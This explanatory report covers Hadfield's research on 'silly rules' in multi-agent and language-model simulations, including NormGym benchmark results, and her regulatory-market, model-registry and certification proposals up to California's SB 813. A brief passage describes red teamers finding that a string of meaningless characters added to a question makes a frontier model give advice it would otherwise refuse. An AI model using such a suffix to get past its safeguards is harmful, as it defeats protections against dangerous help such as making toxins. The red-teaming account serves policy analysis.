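Rules as pointless as writing "brimble" for "because" are common outside the laboratory. A man who wears a yellow tracksuit to a funeral harms nobody, but the other mourners will stare, and a cousin may tell him to go home and change. Societies put a lot of effort into enforcing such rules about clothes, food, greetings and rude words, although it would seem easier to enforce only the rules against things like theft and violence. Since 2018, Hadfield and several groups of computer scientists have used artificial agents to study why societies enforce pointless rules too, and whether AI systems can learn them. According to Hadfield's theory, AI systems will have to learn such rules, because a community's norms are supposed to fill the gaps in their instructions.

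### What a dress code tells people about theft

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) called a rule "silly" if keeping it gives nobody else a direct material benefit, regardless of how much people care about it. A speed limit, by contrast, is an important rule, because each driver who keeps to it makes accidents less likely for others.

Their main example comes from ethnographers who studied the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and they smoke every part over a fire, including the feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows, used nine, and shot most of their game with a shotgun. Other villagers mocked the one man who made extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he did not socialise with them. If an AI system learned arrow-making from the Awá and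 kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, it would break their rules.

The paper proposed that silly rules help people judge whether others will enforce the important ones. Most people seldom see a theft, so they have little evidence about whether their neighbours would help to stop one. They can see much more often how their neighbours react to odd clothes.

In the model, every member of a group knows its rules. The simulation repeatedly picks a rule and pairs two members at random, one as the possible victim of a violation and the other as a bystander. An outsider, the scofflaw, then decides whether to break the rule. Some members are punishers, who would punish any violation they witnessed, and the others never punish. Punishers signal their type beforehand, which lowers their payoff by *c* each time. The scofflaw breaks the rule only when the bystander is not a punisher, so no punishment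 takes place. Members learn by seeing whether the bystander was ready to punish.

Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim neither gains nor loses. Members can leave the group at any time for a payoff of zero. Ignoring the cost of signalling, staying is worthwhile if more than half of the members are punishers, but nobody knows the true share.

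Each member's belief about that share consists of two numbers, α and β, which work like counts of the punishers and non-punishers met so far. The estimated chance that the next bystander is a punisher is

p = α / (α + β)

and each new observation adds 1 to α or to β. To represent a group whose confidence has been shaken, the authors set α = 1.2 and β = 0.8. The estimate is then 0.6, but it rests on the equivalent of only two observations.

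Suppose that the true share is also 0.6, and that a member's first important interaction happens to involve a non-punisher. If the group has only important rules, her estimate becomes

p = 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.8) = 0.40

She now expects to lose by staying, and may soon leave a group that was good for her. In a group where nine interactions in ten are silly, she would typically have had nine silly interactions in the same period. If six of those bystanders were punishers, her estimate is

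p = 7.2 / (7.2 + 4.8) = 0.60

and the one bad experience has done little damage. If the true share were 0.4, she would probably have met about four punishers in the ten interactions. Her estimate would be 5.2 / 12, or 0.43, and she would be right to leave. Either way, she has learned a lot from interactions in which she had nothing to lose as a victim.

But punishers have to signal in silly interactions too. When 60% of members are punishers, the victim in an important interaction gains 0.2 on average. The average member is the victim half the time, so an important interaction is worth 0.1 to them. If each signal lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02, a punisher in the group with many silly rules loses 0.2 for every important interaction, twice what it is worth. If each signal lowers the payoff by 0.0005, the punisher loses only 0.005.

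The simulations support this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran 1,000 groups of 100 members at each setting. When members already had a confident and correct estimate, silly rules brought no benefit, and groups with many of them collapsed more often as signalling reduced payoffs further. The result changed when members were less confident but the true share stayed at 0.6. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were silly survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share fell to 0.4, the groups with many silly rules collapsed fastest. The authors consider this an advantage because members were by then better off outside the group.

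All of this assumes that a punisher punishes every kind of violation. In a real office, the person who complains most about other people's clothes may keep quiet about the manager's fraud. If so, enforcing the dress code would give new staff a false sense of security. The model shows how silly rules could carry information, but measuring how much they carry in practice would require evidence about people.

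The authors also ask, without answering, what would happen if large numbers of machines joined a human group and ignored its silly rules, as self-driving cars might on a motorway. People would then have fewer chances to see whether others enforce rules. The authors are more certain that an AI system should be able to tell silly rules from important ones, so that it gives up the silly ones first in an emergency when it cannot follow them all.

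### The berry experiment

The agents in the 2018 model knew the rules from the start and never had to learn how to punish. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied agents that had to learn everything, in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and was largely a project of the AI company DeepMind.

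Each population consisted of twelve agents, eight of which played at a time in a small two-dimensional world. Each agent was a small neural network that took in the coloured pixels around it and learned by trial and error which movements earned points. Eating a berry earned 4 points. The berries came in 24 colours, and the pink ones were poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a pink berry, an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had caused the drop.

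Agents could also fire a beam at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. When the researchers had made a berry taboo, an agent that ate it was marked with a colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Hitting a marked agent removed the mark and earned the shooter a net 15 points. Each hit still lowered the group's total score, by 20 points if the target was marked and 55 if it was not.

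The researchers compared three sets of rules. In the first, no berry was taboo. In the second, only the poisonous berry was. In the third, one harmless berry was taboo as well, and eating it led to the same mark and punishment. They trained 15 populations under each of the two sets with taboos.

Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry only when there was a taboo on eating it, because punishment then came soon after the mistake. Once they had learned, their groups earned more than the groups without rules, even after subtracting all the losses from punishment.

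The silly rule improved results further, but only temporarily. The researchers divided training into ten periods, and groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth. After a correction for the ten comparisons, the difference remained significant only in the fourth and fifth. The groups with two taboos also spent less time poisoned. Late in training, they ate fewer taboo berries in total than the groups with one taboo, although their world contained twice as many.

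Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. An agent has no reason to avoid a taboo berry until the others have become good at punishing. Punishing is a general skill, since chasing a marked agent and aiming the beam are the same whichever berry the offender ate, whereas complying requires learning which specific berries to leave alone. An extra taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives everyone more practice at punishing. Punishment then becomes quick and reliable, which makes it easier for agents to learn what they did wrong.

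Two further tests support this account, more strongly for populations with only the important rule. Among these, populations that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule added, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance with 15 populations. The researchers also took copies of agents from different stages of training and put each one alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents that had trained with the silly rule approached the poisonous berry less and punished a marked agent sooner. The correlations in this test were −0.86 without the silly rule and −0.46 with it, and the second was again not significant. Nearly all the populations with the silly rule punished a lot, and this lack of variation makes a correlation harder to detect, so the direct comparison between the two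 sets of rules is better evidence.

*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier preprint of the study, reported how the benefit of the silly rule changed with the setting. The benefit tended to be larger when more agents shared the world, when there were more kinds of berry and when the poison took longer to act. None of these trends was steady, and the benefit was largest with eight players, the number in the main experiment. Some populations with only the important rule learned not to shoot unmarked agents but later started again, which did not happen in populations with the silly rule. The effect seems real in this world, but its size depends on how the researchers set the world up.

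The experiment also does not explain how punishment originates. The researchers chose the taboos, built the marks into the world and gave agents 15 points for each correct punishment. They say that they have not shown that punishment would evolve, and that twelve agents are too few to represent a human society. A second important rule that agents often broke would presumably give them the same practice, so the benefit does not seem to depend on the rule being silly.

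### Learning which institution counts

Agents in the berry world could immediately see who had broken a rule because the environment marked offenders. In human groups, several institutions may claim to decide what counts as a violation. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) asked whether a language-model agent can work out which institution's rulings a group follows.

The experiments start from a standard result in game theory. If an agent earns 7 by cooperating and 10 by cheating, a penalty larger than 3 makes cheating the worse choice, so a group can keep everyone cooperating if its members reliably impose such a penalty. When the same agents meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, many schemes of punishment would work, and the group has to settle on one. In Hadfield's theory, courts and similar institutions exist to make that choice. Once the other members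 follow an institution's announcements about what to punish, no member gains by punishing according to a private list.

The experiment used a fruit-picking game called Normative Orchards, in which a newcomer joined a group of agents that the researchers had programmed to follow set rules. Institutions in the orchard approved or disapproved of ways of harvesting. In some versions, there was only one institution and the group ignored it. In others, there were several, and the group treated one as authoritative.

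The newcomer had an added "normative module" that used the newcomer's interactions with the group to infer which institution the others followed. The module then weighed possible actions by the punishment they would bring under that institution's rulings. Sarkar and colleagues found that newcomers with the module identified the right institution faster than those without it, were better at ignoring an institution that had no authority, and reached more stable cooperation.

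Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the normative infrastructure in Hadfield's theory, because the agent has to consult an institution as well as watch its neighbours. But the researchers had fixed the group's loyalty in advance, so the newcomer always had a correct answer to find, unlike in some real disputes over jurisdiction.

### Language models in unfamiliar communities

The "brimble" experiment returned to communities without an institution, where the newcomer could learn the rule only from other agents' behaviour. Wynn and colleagues tried four designs for the extra component that edited the newcomer's answers. The simplest made each answer more like the other agents' answers. The second wrote down its guess at the rule before editing. The third kept notes on what each agent seemed to believe, and the fourth compared answers that had led to cooperation with answers that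 had led to refusal.

Agents in the last two designs, which were meant to focus on punishment, copied irrelevant personal habits somewhat less. But across setups, the agents that followed the rule best also tended to copy the most habits. When copying put them at a disadvantage, Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in the component, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its success at following the rule.

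*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models as newcomers. Hadfield was one of its two senior authors. The newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, with two errands, for example to order at the counter and then leave. Five to nine other agents go about their own business there. A hidden norm applies to everyone, and an agent that breaks it gets a red X that all can see for one step.

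The researchers wrote 50 norms of four types: closing an area or a door, setting a rhythm for moving and waiting, requiring people to queue in a zigzag, and reserving seats by shirt colour. The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the norm and kept a written statement of what it thought the norm was. The researchers then froze that statement and gave the newcomer new errands, in the same layout and in an unfamiliar one. They designed every test so that the shortest route broke the norm.

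| Newcomer | Errands completed | Both errands completed, norm never broken | Same measure in a new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.3% | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.3% | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 99.7% | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human attempt at each norm | 100% | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score roughly doubled when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was discovering the norm. It could mostly follow one that it knew. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, or about four attempts per norm, and the table gives only the best of these. The human figure therefore shows that the tasks are possible, but an average person might do considerably worse.

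The models learned mostly from their own mistakes. Their statements of the norm improved most after they received a red X themselves, less after another agent received one, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. At one point GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly stated that agents had to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It observed other agents break this supposed rule 173 times without penalty, but kept to it until it was itself penalised for a move. This would be a serious weakness in a workplace, because an agent would often have to offend people before it learned their norms.

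The stronger models may be better than the small ones at distinguishing norms from habits. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on eight norms on which it had a perfect score, this time giving all the other agents an irrelevant habit. The model kept its perfect score on six of the eight and never mistook the habit for the norm. This is some evidence against Wynn and colleagues' view that larger models will not fix the problem, but it is limited. The test used only norms that the model had already mastered, and moving around a café is quite different from writing answers to exam questions.

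Training helped only a little. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before training, it never completed its errands without a violation. The best method trained it both to choose acceptable moves and to judge other agents' moves, and raised its success rate to 13.7%, or 7 of 51 test episodes (three for each norm). The trained model still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might gain more from the same training, but the researchers did not try one.

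Unlike the agents in the berry world, the newcomer in NormGym can move or wait but cannot punish anyone, so the results don't show whether these models would enforce a norm sensibly. The proposal that AI agents should help to keep firms honest by refusing to deal with offenders depends on their ability to do so.

NormGym is also much simpler than the settings a deployed system would face. In the benchmark, the norm never changes, the other agents follow scripts, and a red X appears immediately after every violation. Li and colleagues have in mind a care robot that must learn when it may change the television channel in a common room. A resident who objects may only sigh, or complain to a nurse the next morning, while another may welcome the change. No experiment in this line of work has tested an AI system under such conditions.

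### Who did the research

Hadfield is the only person who worked on all six papers. The table shows where the authors worked at the time.

| Paper | Authors | Authors who listed SRI |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2018 | Two computer scientists at Berkeley; Hadfield, in law and business at Toronto, also at the Vector Institute and OpenAI | None |
| Köster and colleagues, 2020 preprint | Two researchers at DeepMind; one computer scientist at Berkeley; Hadfield, at Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI | Hadfield |
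| Köster and colleagues, 2022 | Four researchers at DeepMind; one computer scientist at MIT; Hadfield, at Toronto, the Vector Institute and OpenAI | Hadfield |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2024 | Three AI researchers at Waterloo, one at Toronto and one at MIT; Hadfield, at Toronto | Sarkar and Hadfield |
| Wynn and colleagues, 2026 | Four AI researchers at Johns Hopkins and one at the Vector Institute; Hadfield, at Johns Hopkins | None |
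| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Four AI researchers at Johns Hopkins; Hadfield, at Johns Hopkins and the Vector Institute | None |

SRI contributed less to this work than Hadfield did. The idea of silly rules predates the institute, and SRI was one of six affiliations Hadfield listed on the 2022 paper. All six authors designed the research and helped write the paper, but only the four at DeepMind carried out the experiments. SRI contributed most clearly to *Normative Modules*, whose first author, Atrisha Sarkar, also listed the institute as an affiliation.

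These papers are collaborations between a legal scholar and computer scientists, which is what SRI had promised to encourage. They are much weaker evidence that its risk and ethics researchers worked together. Only Hadfield and Sarkar listed SRI as an affiliation on any of the six papers. One DeepMind author, Laura Weidinger, is well known for research on the social harms of language models, but she did not list SRI, and the berry experiment did not address those harms.

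The research moved with Hadfield when she left Toronto. Li and colleagues thank her Normativity Lab at Johns Hopkins for feedback and say their funding came from a professorship programme there and a Schmidt Sciences programme.

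## Regulatory markets, model registration and certification

Hadfield wanted better institutions for AI companies as well as for AI agents. In December 2019, a few months after her appointment at SRI, she and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, proposed what they called a regulatory market. Governments would set the goals of AI regulation and license private firms to do the regulating, and AI companies would have to hire one of these firms.

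*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) developed an idea from Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. Hadfield and Clark revised the proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), after the release of ChatGPT, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published the current version in 2026.

Hadfield and Clark think legislators and agencies know too little about AI, and move too slowly, to turn a goal such as fair hiring into technical requirements. Governments therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, and unelected people end up settling questions of value. In 2021, for example, the International Organization for Standardization published a report on bias in AI that offers statistical measures of it. They object that discrimination is a matter for judges, juries and specialised regulators, who use richer legal concepts and ultimately answer to the public.

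### How the market would work

A government would set the outcomes it wants in some area. An outcome could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no hiring practices that unjustifiably disadvantage a protected group. Private regulators, which could be businesses or nonprofits, would apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the area would have to buy regulation from a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later.

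A private regulator would get its powers partly from its contract with the company it regulates and partly from the government, which would authorise it to impose requirements and collect fines. The government would keep auditing the results and could suspend or revoke a regulator's licence. In theory, regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because they would all have to achieve the same outcomes.

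In self-regulation, the industry chooses both the goals and the methods. Under existing performance-based rules, the government chooses the goals but leaves the methods to the company it regulates. A regulatory market would instead give the choice of methods to an independent firm whose business is regulation.

Hadfield and Clark mainly hope that regulatory markets would attract money and engineers. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might use machine learning on data from the vehicles to find driving patterns that lead to accidents. They doubt that public agencies would ever build such tools, even if the agencies could hire the engineers. Their doubt seems too sweeping, since the United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in 2023 to provide publicly accountable evaluations of AI systems. But that institute's evaluations are not compulsory, and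 its existence doesn't show that a public agency could do the same for every bank and employer that uses AI.

### One developer in the market

Hadfield and Clark apply the scheme to the risk that someone will use a frontier model, one of the most capable available, to make a biological weapon. Suppose a developer has just trained such a model.

The government has already announced a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. Red teamers attack a model to find out what harm they can get it to do. A group of experts grants the licences. At first, the experts apply the general principle that a red-teaming company's approval should justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks would not get the model to help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" means and may add specific metrics as they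 learn more.

Suppose three companies win licences. The developer compares their fees and speed and hires one. The company's testers discover that adding a string of apparently meaningless characters to a question makes the model give advice it would otherwise refuse to give. They require the developer to fix this. After the fix, the testers test the model again and approve it.

Six months later, the experts themselves attack the approved models. If they find that the developer's regulator missed an obvious weakness, they can revoke the regulator's licence. The developer then has to hire one of the other two companies, and the regulator loses all its clients at once. The scheme relies on regulators fearing that loss more than annoying a customer.

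The same regulators could operate in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition. Three audit training data, three run statistical tests on a system's results, and one asks juries whether a system treats different groups fairly. Canada accepts all seven, Japan rejects the one that uses juries, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that audit training data. A company that hires a regulator that runs statistical tests can sell in all three countries, even though the countries have never agreed on a common standard and may set different targets.

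### Regulators that compete by being lenient

A company that chooses its own regulator might look for a lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate securities they were selling, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark themselves discuss this case and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which happened after the Federal Aviation Administration had relied heavily on Boeing for years to certify its own aircraft.

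Hadfield and Clark blame both failures on weak public oversight. The law deliberately shielded the rating agencies from liability for their errors, and no government body formally supervised them. The aviation regulator had too little money for the job, as government inspectors had repeatedly reported before the crashes. In a regulatory market, a government might have to watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals who cheated. But Hadfield and Clark concede that the scheme fails if a government is unwilling to revoke licences or pay for oversight.

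This is a reasonable answer for hiring software, which many companies make. It is less convincing for frontier models, because few companies build them. If five developers share three regulators, each regulator has one or two clients, and losing one would cut its income by half or entirely. Hadfield and Clark accept that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. So the market would probably be weakest for the models that most worry researchers who study catastrophic risk.

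AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk has to pay for its mistake, whereas a lenient regulator may only lose a licence. Insurers therefore have a better incentive to judge risk accurately for accidents they can afford to cover. Insurance does little about the largest catastrophes, because an insurer cannot lose more than its capital, and nobody could claim compensation after human extinction.

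### What the government can measure

A private regulator's licence would itself be an incomplete contract. If a regulator of self-driving cars could lose its licence only over accidents and congestion, it would have little reason to spend money on anything else. Hadfield and Clark propose combining numerical targets with principles, such as public confidence in road safety. This would help, although it leaves more to the judgment of whoever assesses the regulators.

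China's technical standard for generative AI sets precise numerical requirements. Developers must test a model on at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer and 500 that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. An official can easily check this, but a model that passes may still fail on a question the test left out. Hadfield and Clark note that it is still unknown how these rules affect the quality and cost of AI systems.

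When catastrophes are rare, a government can learn very little about a regulator from its good record. Suppose a strict regulator allows a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year and a lenient one allows 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 99% under the strict regulator and about 90% under the lenient one. After ten such years, the government could hardly tell which regulator it had licensed, although the lenient one allowed ten times the risk.

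The proposal's best answer to this is the expert group's own attacks, which can reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt. But they require a government to employ people who can break frontier models. Hadfield and Clark say their scheme reduces the need for technical experts in government but does not remove it.

### A model of incentives for regulators

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used game theory to study how a government should reward private regulators. In their model, companies race to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work is faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. A regulator decides whether to invest in good tools for detecting unsafe companies. Any company it catches has to slow down.

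Companies see how good their regulator is before they decide how to behave. Some always act safely, some never do, and some do so only when their regulator is good. The researchers assumed that regulators and companies mostly copy peers who earn more, and calculated which combinations of behaviour would be most common in the long run.

They compared two ways for a government to pay regulators. Under a bounty, a regulator gets paid only when it catches an unsafe company. Under a "vigilant" incentive, the government always pays the regulator but takes the money back if the regulator missed unsafe conduct.

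In the main example, good tools cost a regulator 1 and detect an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator without them detects nothing. The government's payment is 1.2. These values give the following payoffs for regulators:

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: good regulator | Bounty: poor regulator | Vigilant: good regulator | Vigilant: poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
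| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The main result follows from the bottom row. Companies of this type behave safely when they see a good regulator, so that regulator catches nobody and earns no bounty, however large the bounty is. Regulators therefore learn to stop investing, and companies behave as they would have without regulation. Under the vigilant incentive, the good regulator keeps its payment because its clients are safe, while the poor one has to return the money.

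Bova and colleagues found that vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest in good tools, and made companies safer in situations where they would otherwise take more risk than was good for them collectively. But some regulators still chose not to invest because, as the top row shows, once all companies are always safe, a poor regulator (one without good tools) earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. Regulators then cut back on good tools, and unsafe companies can return.

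Stricter detection was not always better in the model. When good regulators caught more than about 60% of unsafe companies, companies became cautious even where taking the risk was worthwhile. But the basic model measures society's interest by adding up only the companies' payoffs. The paper notes that a disaster that hurts many other people would justify stricter regulation and more generous payments.

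The payoffs also assume that the government always discovers what a regulator missed. A small extension of the model shows how much depends on this. Let *q* be the chance that the government discovers a missed case, and *g* the size of the payment. If companies are safe only under a good regulator, a good regulator earns *g* − 1 and a poor one earns *g*(1 − *q*) on average. Investing in good tools pays only if

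*g* > 1 / *q*

A payment slightly above 1 is enough if the government discovers every missed case, but it has to exceed 10 if the government discovers only one in ten. For a danger that becomes visible only in a catastrophe, the chance of discovery, *q*, could be very small, and hardly any affordable payment would keep regulators alert.

Bova and colleagues concluded that, under uncertainty, a regulatory market would balance safety against over-regulation better than direct government regulation, but only if the government kept a strong capacity to monitor AI companies. They later published the model in a physics journal, under a title that refers to auditors instead of regulatory markets (Bova et al., 2024). The result applies to any auditors whose pay depends on what they find.

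### A register of large models

A government can't require frontier developers to hire a regulator if it doesn't know who they are. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (July 2023) proposed that countries start by identifying these developers through national registries. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which published the proposal. Tim O'Reilly runs a technology publishing company.

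The register would cover models above a size and capability threshold, set near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Developers would have to tell a secure government office how large a model was, what data and methods they used to train it, and what they knew about its capabilities. They would not hand over the model or the training data. In the United States, the office could be in the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security.

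The office would keep this information confidential to protect trade secrets. The European Union's draft AI Act, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database. The draft imposed other duties on developers, while the register would initially require only disclosure.

Customers would help enforce registration, because using an unregistered model would be illegal, as would offering one. A bank buying an AI service, for example, would want to see proof of registration. A developer that gave false or inadequate information could lose its registration and therefore its right to sell.

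Hadfield and colleagues expected registration to let officials enforce existing laws, such as export controls and restrictions on biological weapons, by showing them who was building powerful models. Officials would also gain the expertise to write better rules later, including licences for particular uses such as managing a power grid. Most registered developers would be harmless, but a developer who avoided such a light duty would deserve a closer look.

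This last argument depends on some other way to detect developers who don't register. A secretive group that trained a model for its own use would have no customers to ask whether it was registered. The threshold would also need frequent revision, because many models have surpassed GPT-4 since 2023.

Hadfield developed the idea further with McKernon, Glasser and a third co-author in *AI model registries*, which proposes that developers report a model before releasing it to the public. That deadline is late for risks that arise while a developer is using a powerful model inside the company to write code or help build its successor.

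Three months after the 2023 proposal, a US executive order required developers of certain powerful models to report their red-team test results to the Secretary of Commerce. The proposed register would also have had developers report to the government, but the proposal had not listed test results, and several other people were calling for more visibility at the time, so the similarity does not show that the order drew on the proposal. The government rescinded the order in January 2025.

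### Certification and Canada's failed bill

SRI itself worked on certification, a milder form of oversight. In late 2020 it joined the World Economic Forum and AI Global, a nonprofit that later became the Responsible AI Institute, in a project to create a certification mark for AI systems. A hospital buying diagnostic software could see from such a mark that an outside body had checked the product. But certification was voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

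The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, might have given companies a stronger reason to seek outside checks. It would have required companies responsible for "high-impact" systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results, with much of the detail left to later regulations. A minister who suspected a violation could have ordered the company to hire an independent auditor at its own expense. This power is much narrower than a regulatory market, in which every company would need a regulator even if no one suspected a violation.

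The bill died in January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended all unfinished government legislation. Certification returned in Canada's AI strategy of June 2026, which included a programme for trusted AI. SRI's earlier project had a similar aim, but so did many certification schemes elsewhere, so the similarity is not evidence that SRI influenced the strategy.

### From the proposal to California law

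There is better evidence of influence in California, although it concerns Hadfield and Clark rather than SRI. In 2025 a state senator introduced SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private governance of AI. In its *Response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Fathom says it was inspired by the work of many scholars and names *Regulatory Markets* as an example, but does not mention SRI.

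Hadfield also promoted the bill herself. Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Private Governance* presented it as a proposal by her and Fathom's Andrew Freedman. AI Frontiers credits Hadfield with regulatory markets but traces Fathom's model legislation to the policy writer Dean Ball, who proposed a version called private governance. The two accounts are compatible, since a bill can have several sources.

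The 2025 bill let the state's attorney general approve private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications. Certification was voluntary, but if a certified product injured someone, a court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described this presumption as civil immunity.

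In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a developer needs a regulator in order to operate. The 2025 bill replaced this requirement with liability protection for certified developers. A developer would pay for certification if the protection was worth more than the fee, and victims would bear part of the losses from any certifier's mistake.

Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) announced an open letter from academics, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, supporting the bill. Hinton is another person at SRI connected to the bill, but he signed as a professor at the University of Toronto.

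Legislators then changed the bill several times. The June 2026 version would have created a state commission to write standards for AI auditors, including advanced standards for products that went well beyond the legal minimum. The final version dropped the commission as well. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the official digests, the bill became law on September 9, 2026. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to take steps towards selecting and regulating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks.

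| | Hadfield and Clark's market | SB 813 in 2025 | SB 813 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the private bodies | A government licensing agency | The attorney general | The Government Operations Agency |
| Must developers hire one? | Yes | No | No such duty in the official digest |
| What a developer gains | Permission to operate | A presumption of reasonable care in some lawsuits | No legal protection in the official digest |

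The final law keeps the idea that a state should select and oversee private experts who assess AI. It omits both the obligation that would have created a market for their services and the protection from lawsuits that was meant to replace that obligation. Fathom's statement is good evidence that Hadfield and Clark influenced the bill at the start, but most of what made their proposal distinctive was gone by the time the bill became law.

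California enacted AB 1405, which concerns the registration of AI auditors, on the same day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) described an early version that would have enrolled auditors with the state and set minimum standards for any AI audit that state law required. This would make it easier to exclude dishonest auditors, but it would not oblige any company to hire an auditor. There is no particular reason to trace the law to SRI, since the original bill came from a different legislator and public registration of auditors is common in other professions.

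Connecticut went further in spring 2026, passing a law that lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a company in court without shielding it completely. In a statement that Fathom published, Hadfield praised the law in the terms of her own model, in which government sets the outcomes and licensed experts check them. She saw her idea in the law, but her statement doesn't show that its drafters got it from her.

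The closest match is the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill that members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations to audit their risk management and report to federal officials. Unlike California's law, it would create a compulsory market. AI Frontiers objects that these developers would typically still choose and pay their own auditors.

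### Ties to AI companies

Clark and Hadfield both had ties to companies that their proposed regulatory market would regulate. Clark worked at OpenAI when they wrote the first version of the proposal and at Anthropic, which he co-founded, when they revised it. Hadfield was a policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. The first version lists OpenAI among her affiliations, along with SRI, the Vector Institute and a research centre at Berkeley.

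These ties don't make the proposals wrong, and some of the proposals go against the companies' immediate interests. Clark and Hadfield wrote in the first version that self-regulation leaves power with companies that have a conflict of interest. While Hadfield was still advising OpenAI, she and her co-authors argued in their register proposal that company executives should not have exclusive control over decisions about AI, however well they meant. A registration threshold slightly above GPT-4 would have exempted the model OpenAI was already selling but covered its successor.

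Still, large companies could benefit from such rules. A regulator's fee matters less to a rich company than to a small competitor, and a licensed regulator's approval may reassure customers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for compulsory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties. Anthropic, Clark's employer, therefore now supports part of what he and Hadfield proposed.

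The more practical worry is who would staff the private regulators. Hadfield and Clark want engineers to leave AI companies and start regulatory businesses, because engineers there know the technology best. They mention METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, as a possible template. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Former employees understand what to look for, but they may have friends at the company they inspect, or hope to return. Hadfield and Clark list shared professional networks among the ways industries capture their regulators, and their scheme would create many such networks.

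### Biased hiring and biological weapons

The proposals were meant to cover the concerns of both research communities at SRI. The first version of the regulatory market proposal opens with racial bias in software that American courts use for bail and sentencing, and works through an example of attacks on commercial drones. The revised version discusses both hiring and biological weapons. But the instruments do not suit both kinds of harm equally well.

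A regulatory market looks more practical for discrimination in hiring than for catastrophic risk. Many companies make or use hiring software, so several regulators could find enough clients. The government would also get useful evidence quickly. Suppose a tool approves 30% of 1,000 applicants from one group and 24% of 1,000 equally qualified applicants from another. A gap that large would occur by chance only about once in 400 times. Within weeks, an official could question the regulator that approved the tool. By contrast, ten years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of one.

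People disagree about what fair hiring requires. Equal approval rates may not be the right target if applicants' qualifications differ, and the past decisions used to judge qualifications may be biased. Hadfield and Clark's imaginary regulator that uses juries is an interesting response because jurors can weigh considerations that a statistic leaves out. People disagree less about the goal of stopping terrorists from making toxins, but it is much harder to know whether a regulator has achieved it.

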